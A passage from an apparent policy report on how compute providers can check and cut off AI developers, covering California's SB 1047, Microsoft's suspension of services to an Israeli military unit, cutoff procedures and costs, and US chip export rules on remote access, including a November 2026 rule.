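Proof of notification requires no new technology. If a developer had to notify the European Commission or file a disclosure statement in New York, its provider could ask for the receipt and confirm it with the agency. The provider would then know that the developer had submitted something, but not whether it was true.

Better technology will not make every duty checkable. A trusted execution environment could prove that Pellworth ran a test and got a certain score, but not that it was the right test or that the company drew sensible conclusions from it. An expert with access to the model and the people who built it would have to judge that. Pellworth's compute provider also can't check its incident reports, because it might never hear about the incidents. If one of Pellworth's models helped somebody commit a serious crime, the police or a user might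 tell Pellworth but not the provider.

| Developer's duty | Can a provider check it? | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Report the size of a training run | Yes | Chip counts, hours and measured utilization; uncertain close to the threshold, and needs shared records if the run is split |
| Describe the type of workload correctly | Yes, for large jobs | Chip readings and network traffic; disguise and reinforcement learning make it harder |
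| Notify the government | Yes | A receipt confirmed with the agency; doesn't show that the notice was accurate |
| Follow rules on training data | Perhaps later | Signed proof from a trusted execution environment; not yet proven for large training runs |
| Run required evaluations | Perhaps later | Signed proof that a test ran and what it scored; doesn't show that the test was suitable |
| Do safety work of good quality | No | Requires expert judgment and access to the model and staff |
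| Report safety incidents | No | Most incidents happen where the provider can't see them |

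## When a provider cuts off a customer, in California's SB 1047 and at Microsoft

Once a compute provider has good evidence that a customer has broken a rule, someone has to decide whether to cut off the customer's computing power. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of the largest clusters to be able to cut customers off, but the governor vetoed it. A year later, Microsoft enforced its own terms of service by switching off some services to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense.

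### What SB 1047 asked of providers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was mainly about developers, who would have had to take reasonable care that their largest models did not cause "critical harm," such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A separate section applied to anyone who operated a "computing cluster," defined as a set of machines that could train AI, with a network faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations a second.

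Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers or about 50,000 with 8-bit numbers, and the bill did not specify which to use. Pellworth, the fictional developer in the worked check, rents 40,000 H100s and passes 10^26 operations in 86 days, but its cluster would be too small on either measure. Its provider would have had duties under the bill only if those chips shared a network with enough others to reach that speed.

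The duties would have begun when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model." Until 2027, this would have meant a model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, or one made by fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. A state agency would then have set new thresholds for the number of operations.

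The operator would have collected the customer's identity, business purpose, email address, telephone number, and means and source of payment. It would then have assessed whether the customer intended to train a covered model. Each time the customer used that much computing again, the operator would have had to confirm the information and repeat the assessment. It would also have logged the IP addresses from which the customer used or administered the machines, with dates and times. The operator would have had to keep records of all this for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request. It would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

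Unlike the rule the Commerce Department had proposed that January, the bill made no exception for American customers. But it required less of operators, who would not have had to identify a company's beneficial owners and would have had to report a training run only if the attorney general requested the records.

The bill required operators to be able to cut off a customer but did not specify when they should do so. Developers had to describe in a safety protocol when they would shut down their own models, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The section on operators had no such requirements. The attorney general could have sought an injunction against a developer that broke the law, and operators would presumably have acted mostly in response to court orders. If an operator cut off a customer on its own suspicions and the customer sued, the section on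 operators gave it no protection.

An operator that failed in these duties could have faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for related violations. If a developer's violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $200 million to train, that would be $20 million and $60 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages, but a $50,000 fine would matter little to a provider with a $200 million customer. Under the Commerce Department's proposal, the maximum fine was twice the value of the transaction.

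### Objections and the veto

A coalition of business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the governor to veto the bill, calling the customer checks "extremely intrusive and industry-killing." It objected that operators would have to collect personal data and predict what customers intended to do, and warned that customers would leave American cloud companies.

The privacy objection is weak because operators already hold most of this information for billing, and the bill let them accept a company's contact details in place of an individual's. The complaint about prediction is stronger, because the bill gave operators no test for judging a customer's intentions. But the letter overstated the problem by claiming that operators would have to predict whether a customer would "deploy" a covered model. The final bill required them to assess only whether a customer intended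 to train one, which is easier to judge from the size of an order. The letter gave no examples to support its claim that customers would leave, and a developer that needs this much computing has few other providers to choose from.

NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, criticized the definition of a covered model. The $100 million test used the average market price of cloud computing, but large customers negotiate their own prices and discounts. This could have left operators unsure whether models that cost close to $100 million were covered. Discounts would have made little difference for a run of 10^26 operations on H100s, which would cost more than $100 million even at half the rental price of November 2026.

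Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Google was a compute provider as well as a developer, so it would probably have had duties under both parts of the bill.

Governor Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. He argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He mentioned compute providers only once, when summarizing the bill, and did not criticize their duties. But his main argument would also count against those duties, because a provider can see how large a training run is but usually can't see what the finished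 model is for.

SB 53, which California passed a year later, contains none of the provider duties. The text in AGORA keeps SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but places its safety duties only on developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the most controversial provisions that the legislature dropped, including annual audits, pre-training safety requirements and penalties tied to the cost of computing. The list also includes the developers' duty to be able to shut down their models, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. That criticism does not apply to providers, who can turn off their own machines. The list does not mention the provider duties.

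### Microsoft and Israel's Ministry of Defense

In early 2025, the Associated Press and *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, in the war in Gaza. Some Microsoft employees protested, and the company came under pressure to explain what it was selling. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm for additional fact-finding, which included interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents. It reported no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms of service. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

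Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) describes a joint investigation published on August 6 by *The Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language *Local Call*. The outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this. Nine days after the investigation was published, the company announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultant.

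Microsoft's president told employees on September 25 that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The reviewers had examined Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They had not opened any of the ministry's files, because Microsoft does not access customers' content in this type of investigation.

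Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, and kept the rest of its business with the ministry. Smith said the decision did not affect the company's cybersecurity work for Israel. This is the company's own account of its conduct, given while the review was still under way.

Critics of Microsoft had wanted it to act much sooner. The New Arab reported that a dozen employees had been fired or arrested after protests over the company's role in the war. *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, published by the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, noted that the decision reversed the company's position of a few months earlier. The Israeli military did not respond to *The Guardian*'s request for comment. A customer in its position could object that Microsoft had cut it off over allegations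 from anonymous sources without examining the data in question.

The case is good evidence that a provider can enforce some of its rules without reading a customer's files. Microsoft knew how much storage the ministry used, where it was and which AI services the ministry had bought. Messages from Microsoft's employees could show what they knew about the purpose. These records were enough to justify switching off particular services.

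However, the records had not been enough to reveal the problem. The May review also drew on internal documents and found no violation. Microsoft said a second review was needed because of the "additional and precise allegations" in the August report, and Smith credited *The Guardian* with sources who had information Microsoft could not access. The records were useful once the company knew what to look for, much as the IRS mostly consults banks' reports after it has a suspect.

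Microsoft had a harder job than a provider looking for a large training run. Stored phone calls take up the same space as other audio, and whether they break the rules depends on whose calls they are and how the customer got them. Training above a threshold breaks a notification rule because of its size, which the provider can estimate itself. The Microsoft case is more like enforcing rules about what a model learns from or what people use it for. To enforce those, a provider would probably need whistleblowers, journalists or investigators to tell it where to look.

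The decision also came late. Microsoft acted 50 days after the August investigation, but Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of it. Intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services, according to an excerpt of the report published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper. If the sources were right, Microsoft's decision ended its own involvement but not the surveillance.

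### Choosing a response and who orders it

A provider has several options short of closing an account, and a law would have to define who can order each one and when. One reasonable principle is that the harder an action is to undo, the more evidence it should take and the less the provider should decide alone. A scheme built on that principle might look like this:

| Response | Reason for using it | Who decides | Notice and appeal |
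|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a new order | The customer fails an identity check or lacks a required approval | Provider | Written reasons; the customer can correct the record or ask the regulator to review it |
| Hold an order | Proof of notification is missing | Provider | Ends as soon as the agency confirms the receipt |
| Reduce the number of chips | A dispute is unresolved as a run nears the threshold | Regulator | A few days' notice and a quick review |
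| Pause the job | Strong evidence of a serious violation | Regulator, or the provider in an emergency | Time to save the work; a hearing within days |
| Terminate the account | A proven violation that is grave or repeated | Regulator after a hearing, or a court | Full notice, and an appeal before the order takes effect |

Refusals and holds are the easiest to get right, because the customer has not started work and it is easy to check whether a document is missing. They can still hurt a small developer if the provider just wants to avoid the trouble of investigating it, as some banks did with money transmitters. Giving customers a right to written reasons would help expose this.

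Reducing the number of chips a customer can use gives the regulator more time to settle a dispute. Suppose the provider questions Pellworth on day 43, when its run is halfway to the threshold. With all 40,000 chips, the run would cross the threshold in another 43 days. With 20,000, it would take about 86, which gives the regulator six more weeks. However, engineers usually set up a large training job for a particular number of chips, so Pellworth would probably have to stop, reconfigure the job and restart it.

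A developer can resume a paused training job from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. Developers save checkpoints regularly in case chips fail. If the provider cuts the power without warning, the developer loses the work done since the last checkpoint. If the provider gives notice, the developer can save that work, but it can also send a copy of the model elsewhere. A 100-gigabit link could carry Pellworth's terabyte-sized model in 80 seconds. The provider should therefore restrict traffic leaving the cluster before it tells the customer to save its work.

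Pausing inference is riskier than pausing training because it interrupts everyone who relies on the model, which may include hospitals or utilities. If the regulator suspects a violation in training, it could pause the training cluster and leave the customer's public services running. An emergency might justify pausing both. Heim and colleagues' examples of systems a provider might disable include one that spreads like a computer worm, and a provider could hardly wait for a hearing before shutting that down.

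A provider that terminates a customer must also decide what to do with the customer's data. Returning the model lets the customer continue training it at another company, but deleting it may leave the regulator without its best evidence. The provider could keep a sealed copy until the appeal ends and let the customer retrieve only unrelated files, although it might need the customer's help to identify them. Termination also works poorly if other providers don't know about it, as the reported move from Microsoft to Amazon suggests.

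When a government in the United States orders a cutoff, constitutional due process generally entitles the customer to notice and a chance to respond, though officials can sometimes act first in an emergency. A federal agency would need new powers to order a cutoff for a domestic training run. When a provider acts under its own contract, the customer has only the protections in that contract. Microsoft discussed its decision with the ministry, but Smith did not mention any appeal to an outside party.

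A provider that is liable for every wrongful pause will hesitate to act even when the evidence is good. With full immunity, it would have little reason to check its evidence, and might even use the rules as an excuse to hold back a rival to its own AI business. Banks are protected from lawsuits for reporting a customer, but a report harms an innocent customer much less than a shutdown does.

The law could divide liability according to who made the decision. A provider that followed a government order in good faith would not be liable, and the government would compensate the customer if the order proved wrong. A provider that acted alone in an emergency would avoid liability only if it had reasonable grounds and told the regulator immediately. Otherwise, the customer could sue it for breach of contract. Having to compensate customers would give the government a financial reason to check the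 evidence before ordering a pause, although it might also make the government too cautious.

### The price of a mistaken pause

A 40,000-chip cluster provides 960,000 chip-hours a day. In late November 2026, renting an H100 cost about $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Wrongly pausing the cluster would therefore waste about $2.8 million of computing a day:

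40,000 × 24 × $2.95 ≈ $2.83 million

A week would cost almost $20 million, depending on the customer's rate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave an average of $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. At those rates, a pause would cost between $2.6 million and $3.4 million a day. The discounts that NetChoice described could lower the cost for a customer this large. But the H100 is an old chip by now. The newer B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in November, so pausing 40,000 of those would cost about $9.1 million a day.

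If the provider charges for the idle time, the customer pays this rent for chips it can't use. Otherwise, the provider loses the rent, because it has to keep the chips available for when the customer resumes. The estimate also leaves out the salaries of idle engineers, the revenue from a delayed product and the advantage rivals gain in the meantime. For a frontier developer, those losses could be larger than the rent.

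At these prices, a provider could not afford to pause every job its software flagged. In the worked check, a classifier with 95% accuracy wrongly flagged about 50 of 1,000 large jobs. Pausing a cluster this size for a day after each false flag would waste about $140 million a year. Ruling out the small jobs first would leave four or five false flags and reduce the waste to about $13 million. Asking the customer a few questions would cost almost nothing and clear up many of the rest.

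Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for an operator's first violation would have been $50,000, enough to rent 40,000 H100s for about 25 minutes. An operator worried about being sued for a mistaken shutdown would have had a much stronger financial reason to leave the machines running than to shut them down.

### Closing an account and blocking a model

A provider can close an account in minutes because it controls the account's passwords, machines and billing. It can also disable part of an account, as Microsoft did when it switched off some of the ministry's subscriptions. The provider doesn't need to know what is in the customer's files to do either.

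A model, by contrast, is one or more files on rented machines that the customer controls, and the provider usually can't tell one model from another. Even if a regulator supplied an exact copy of a banned model's weights and the customer let the provider search for it, the search could easily fail. Encrypting the file or saving it in a different format would stop it from matching the copy. A little more training would change the weights themselves, and the model might remain just as dangerous.

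The legislature anticipated part of this problem by defining a "covered model derivative" in SB 1047 to include unmodified copies, copies with further training and copies combined with other software. A developer's shutdown had to cover every such copy the developer controlled. Once somebody else had downloaded or stolen the weights, the developer could no longer shut down that copy. A compute provider could do so only if the copy was on its machines and the provider knew which ones.

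Blocking a model is easier when the provider runs it for customers as a finished service, because the provider then knows which model answers each request. This is why Microsoft could disable AI services. An honest developer could also make blocking easier by keeping each large model in its own subscription, so the provider could shut one down without affecting the others. A provider can sometimes isolate a misbehaving model without identifying it, for example by cutting a group of machines off from the network when they start attacking other computers.

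Approving models may eventually be more practical than banning them. The machines in a protected cluster could use trusted execution environments to prove that they were running only models on an approved list. Any unlisted model would fail this check, including a modified copy of a banned one. But developers constantly produce new versions, and a regulator would have to approve each one or allow changes within set limits. A customer with a banned model could also still look for a provider that didn't require the check.

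## US chip export rules that make data centers answer for their customers

While its rule on identifying cloud customers was unfinished, the Commerce Department used chip export rules to give data centers some of the same work. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who may receive advanced AI chips and sets conditions that data centers must accept to get them. Since 2024, more of those conditions have concerned the data centers' own customers. Under the latest rule, in force since November 19, 2026, an overseas data center may need a license to rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

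### Why renting a chip was not an export

In January 2009, BIS advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export meant sending hardware or software abroad, or making software available for download there. A customer who runs a program on a rented machine gets the results, but the machine stays where it is.

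The opinions became much more important in October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia chip could still rent time on one, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The speech-recognition company iFlyTek, for example, rented access to Nvidia A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access a "path of least resistance" around the controls.

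In the most prominent recent case, the suspicions concern the chips themselves. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after reports about ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and Commerce released its rule on remote access within days. (Nvidia reinstated Huang a week later.)

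Smuggled chips and rented chips call for different checks. Shipping restricted chips to China without a license was already illegal. An inspector can check for missing chips by counting those that remain, but a count wouldn't detect rental by a company like iFlyTek, because the chips it rented would still be in their racks. Only the data center's customer records would show who was using them.

### Approved data centers and the AI Diffusion Rule

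In 2024, the US Commerce Department extended its "validated end user" program to data centers. An overseas operator that passed a government review could receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, it had to tell officials about its customers and its physical and digital security, and agree to inspections. Because the program was voluntary, it placed no duties on operators that didn't join.

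The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, would have gone much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and, for the first time, controlled the export of some closed models' weights. It offered easier access to operators that met security standards, dividing them into "universal" validated end users, which could build in many countries, and "national" ones, which were approved for only one. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule was meant to supply companies and countries that accepted the safeguards and keep the chips from everyone else.

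Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. After protests from the industry and American allies, the Commerce Department announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

That announcement created some confusion about whether an older requirement still applied. Exporters already needed a license before the AI Diffusion Rule to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere outside the United States. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the 2025 announcement as an opening for such shipments, and says it is unclear how many chips were sent in the following year. Commerce then issued guidance that the requirement still applied.

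Beijing criticized the guidance, but lawyers interviewed for *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) said it was more a clarification than a new restriction. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) also treats it as a clarification, because the requirement was older than the rule that Commerce had stopped enforcing. The two accounts are compatible, since some exporters may have wrongly acted as if the requirement had lapsed. The guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had, and it did not address renting. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license to buy a chip but could rent the same chip from a Malaysian data center without one.

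### Licenses to sell H200s to China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to sell some chips to China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. BIS previously denied licenses for these chips by default, but it now reviews applications case by case if the exporter meets several conditions.

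Two of the conditions concern the customers of the data center that receives the chips. The data center must have rigorous know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also give the Bureau of Industry and Security a list of remote users who are in, or have a parent company based in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, according to the bureau's text. American officials can therefore review these users before the chips leave the country.

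An independent laboratory must also confirm that the chips are what the exporter says they are, which prevents anyone from shipping a faster chip under the H200's name. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the laboratory must test the chips in the United States, have no conflict of interest and not be controlled by a company from an embargoed country. It can test a sample from each batch if it chooses the sample itself. Finally, for each product, exporters can ship to China and Macau no more than half as many units as they ship to customers for use in the United States.

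The laboratory test is the strongest of these checks, but it covers only the hardware. The customer list describes the data center's plans on the day of the application, so it will go out of date as customers change. After that, BIS mostly has to rely on a Chinese data center to screen users on behalf of the American government. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that selling H200s to China creates enforcement problems and gives Chinese developers more computing power than they would otherwise have.

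### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence," following an executive order that renamed the technology.

BIS put a condition on the chips in a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. Renting out computing power is still not an export in itself. A company needs a license to export an advanced chip, send it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country if the company knows the chip will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that are based in Macau or an embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is based there. The embargoed countries ("Country Group D:5" in the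 regulations) include China, Iran and North Korea. The rule applies whether the data center provides access directly or through somebody else, such as a reseller.

Computing power is significant if its total processing performance (TPP), the government's measure of chip speed, exceeds 12,000,000. The count covers a single data center or several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unit, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two connected buildings.

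"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the 2024 cloud-customer proposal. If an operator rents 1,000 chips to a new Singapore company whose directors all live in Shanghai, and never asks who owns it, officials could argue that the operator deliberately ignored the obvious. The rule also requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate whether people or companies in the embargoed countries have any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers.

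The condition still applies after delivery. Under the export regulations, putting a chip to a new use within the same foreign country can count as a transfer, even if nobody moves the chip. An operator that bought its chips for European customers would need a license before renting a large enough number of them to a Chinese company. The condition applies to whoever has the chips, even if they took no part in the original sale.

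American export rules usually exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts. BIS also ruled out that exemption here, so a server assembled abroad is still covered because of the American chips inside it.

BIS will review license applications case by case. Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to these customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions." The public can comment until January 19, less than a month before that deadline, so BIS would have to act quickly to change anything for existing customers.

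The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems," such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. It also makes an exception for some shipments already on their way when it took effect.

BIS now requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because it considers these countries more likely than most to let chips be diverted. Companies based in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments, which Stan says it must do monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without these licenses, while a local competitor has to apply for them.

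### How much computing the threshold allows

TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, that is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The result is almost the same for 8-bit numbers, so TPP avoids the ambiguity over number formats in California's SB 1047. The November threshold works out to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

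Newer chips reach it sooner. About 330 of Nvidia's B200s would be enough.

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of frontier AI. At the 34% utilization that Heim and colleagues assume, it would perform about 2.55 × 10^17 operations a second. To reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws, it would need:

10^26 ÷ (2.55 × 10^17) ≈ 3.9 × 10^8 seconds, or more than 12 years

But a developer can train a capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, by Epoch AI's estimate, which the same 758 chips could perform in about six months. BIS also wants to restrict running advanced models, which takes less computing than training them. A low threshold makes sense if the aim is to keep China from using American chips for advanced AI.

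The rule makes much less sense as a way to find frontier training runs, because it does not apply to most of the companies that could carry one out. The table shows how it would treat several customers, assuming each data center has no other customers from embargoed countries.

| Customer and use | License needed under section 744.24? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company rents 1,000 H100s in Finland to train a language model | Yes | Its parent is Chinese and the chips total 15.8 million TPP |
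| The same subsidiary rents 700 H100s | No | The chips total 11.1 million TPP |
| It rents 1,000 H100s to recommend products in an online shop | No | Commercial recommender systems are exempt |
| A French company rents 40,000 H100s in Finland and trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | No | Neither the company nor its parent is from an embargoed country |
| A Shanghai company rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia | Probably not | The chips never left the United States |

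Surprisingly, the rule does not cover data centers in the United States. Delivering a chip from one American address to another is not an export, and BIS describes the rule as a restriction on overseas data centers. The 2024 cloud-customer proposal would have covered domestic data centers, and a remote-access bill that the House has passed might also cover them.

### What an operator has to find out

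To obey the November rule, an operator has to do much of what Heim and colleagues ask of compute providers. It has to establish who owns its customers, keep a running total of what each one uses, and refuse or limit those that would take it over the threshold without a license.

The ownership check is probably the hardest of these tasks. Operators can easily recognize a subsidiary of a known Chinese parent, but not a Chinese-owned holding company in a country with secret ownership records. They must also look for ownership and control that would not trigger the license requirement, such as a Chinese investor's minority stake in a Singapore company. Without a clear standard for how far to look, some may decide it is safer to turn away anyone with a connection to China, much as banks closed money transmitters' accounts.

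Counting the chips is easier, since the operator can read the number from its own contracts. It needs to add new orders to old ones, because a customer with 700 H100s crosses the threshold by ordering another 60. It also needs to know whether BIS will apply the limit to each customer or to several combined, since two unrelated Chinese tenants renting 400 H100s each would cross it only if counted together. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on how BIS calculates the total, and that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to these customers from what they provide to everyone else.

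The recommender exemption depends on what the customer uses the chips for, which an operator can't learn from a contract alone. ByteDance, for example, uses AI to recommend videos and also trains language models. If it rented 10,000 chips abroad for recommendations, it could later switch some of them to language models. The operator would then need a license for the new use, but might not notice the change.

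Detecting that switch is harder than telling training from inference, because developers train recommender systems too. Heim and colleagues doubt that software for sorting jobs by model type would do as well in a working data center as in tests. So for now, an operator would probably have to rely on the customer's declaration and ask questions if the customer's network traffic or memory use changed sharply.

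Most of the information stays with the operator, as it would under the 2024 proposal. BIS learns about a customer when somebody applies for a license. It would not routinely hear about a customer that an operator refused, even though that customer might then try another operator. Requiring operators to report refusals would help BIS recognize companies that do this.

### Reactions to the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Although BIS did not choose the wording, it still has to run the licensing and answer companies' questions about what the rule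 says.

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the release, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). If China penalized data centers for turning away Chinese customers, an operator in Singapore might have to break one country's rules to follow the other's.

Companies also have reason to worry about their past business. Morrison Foerster objects that the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese customers remotely. For more than 17 years, operators could assume from the 2009 opinion that renting out computing power was legal. The objection seems fair if they relied on that opinion in good faith, but that argument would not protect an operator that knowingly helped a customer obtain the physical chips.

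Supporters of tighter controls had waited a long time for the rule. Before its release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Commerce was able to move quickly because, as Johnson explains, it relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose the rule without first asking for comments. The cloud-customer proposal went through the ordinary process and is still pending.

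### Where customers could go instead

Critics of the 2024 cloud-customer proposal warned that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries. That is harder under the November rule because the restrictions apply to the chips wherever they are. A Chinese developer that leaves an American provider for a Malaysian or French one will usually find the same Nvidia chips there, with the same license requirement. An operator that ignored the rule could lose its supply of new chips, which would seriously threaten a business that has to replace its hardware every few years.

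A developer could still stay under the threshold by dividing its work among operators. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers, it would have 7,000 chips without exceeding the threshold at any of them. It could use them to run models for the public, since each group of chips can run a model on its own. Training one model across all ten would require constant traffic between them, and BIS might then decide that they were linked, but no operator would know about the other nine.

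A subsidiary of a Chinese company remains covered wherever it is, but a Chinese startup could also avoid the rules by moving its headquarters to Singapore, so that it has no Chinese parent. Some startups would be leaving China for good, while others might keep most of their staff and research there. An operator would find it hard to tell these cases apart from incorporation papers alone.

Customers can also switch to chips from other countries. China is building its own AI chip industry, and every customer the United States turns away is a potential buyer for companies such as Huawei. Commerce warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export rules even outside the United States, because Huawei had probably used American technology to make them. The warning may deter a data center in Malaysia that also wants to buy from Nvidia, but it is unlikely to deter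 one in China that has already lost access to Nvidia's best chips.

There is a good argument for letting Chinese companies rent chips under supervision instead. An operator can monitor how a customer uses rented chips and cut off access within minutes, but the US government cannot switch off an H200 after it reaches a Chinese data center. If the November rule leads Chinese developers to buy H200s under the January rule, the United States will have given up the form of access it could most easily control.

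Supporters of a ban could reply that supervision works only if operators are willing and able to do it, and that a developer who loses access keeps any model it has already trained. Case-by-case licensing allows a compromise in which BIS approves some rentals on condition that the operator monitors and reports on the work, but BIS could also use it to refuse nearly everyone.

### Getting other countries to take part

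Relocation would be a bigger problem for an AI safety scheme like the one Heim and colleagues propose, which would apply to developers from every country. Researchers have suggested two ways to bring other governments into such a scheme.

The first is an international body like the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. The FATF publishes standards for governments to put into their own laws, since it can't pass laws itself. Teams of experts from other countries assess how well each government has done so, and countries with serious weaknesses go on a public list. Banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as riskier, which gives the listed governments a strong reason to improve.

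A body for computing similar to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) could set a common threshold, list what providers must find out about large customers, and check that national regulators enforce the rules. It could also arrange for providers in different countries to share records, which would help them catch a training run split across borders. It would have far fewer companies to cover than the FATF does.

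The comparison with the FATF is weaker when it comes to putting pressure on countries. A country on the FATF's list suffers because almost every economy depends on international banking. A country with loose rules on computing might attract customers, and would suffer only if other countries withheld something it needed. Membership would also be hard to settle. China and the United States both belong to the FATF and both want to stop money laundering, but a body that mainly enforced American chip controls would have little to offer China.

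The other approach is to supply advanced chips only to countries that join the scheme. This would provide the missing pressure, at least while the best chips depend on American technology. A government that wanted large data centers would have to make them check their customers. BIS already threatens something similar in the November rule. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the export control system.

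The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to putting this approach into practice. It ended partly because allies objected to a worldwide licensing system that the US had designed and could change without them. A narrower offer might be easier to accept. Malaysia and the other four countries already need licenses for advanced chips, so BIS could drop that requirement for any of them that passed a law on customer checks and let outside experts assess how well it worked. Local data centers would then have a reason to lobby for the law, because it would give them the same access to chips as their American competitors.

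## Developers that own their data centers

Checks on customers work best when the provider and the developer are separate companies with different interests. This is unusual among frontier developers. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) train models in data centers they run themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, but from companies that own shares in them, depend on their business, or both.

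### Who runs the frontier developers' chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, converted into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s:

| Developer | Main owners of its chips | Estimated use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
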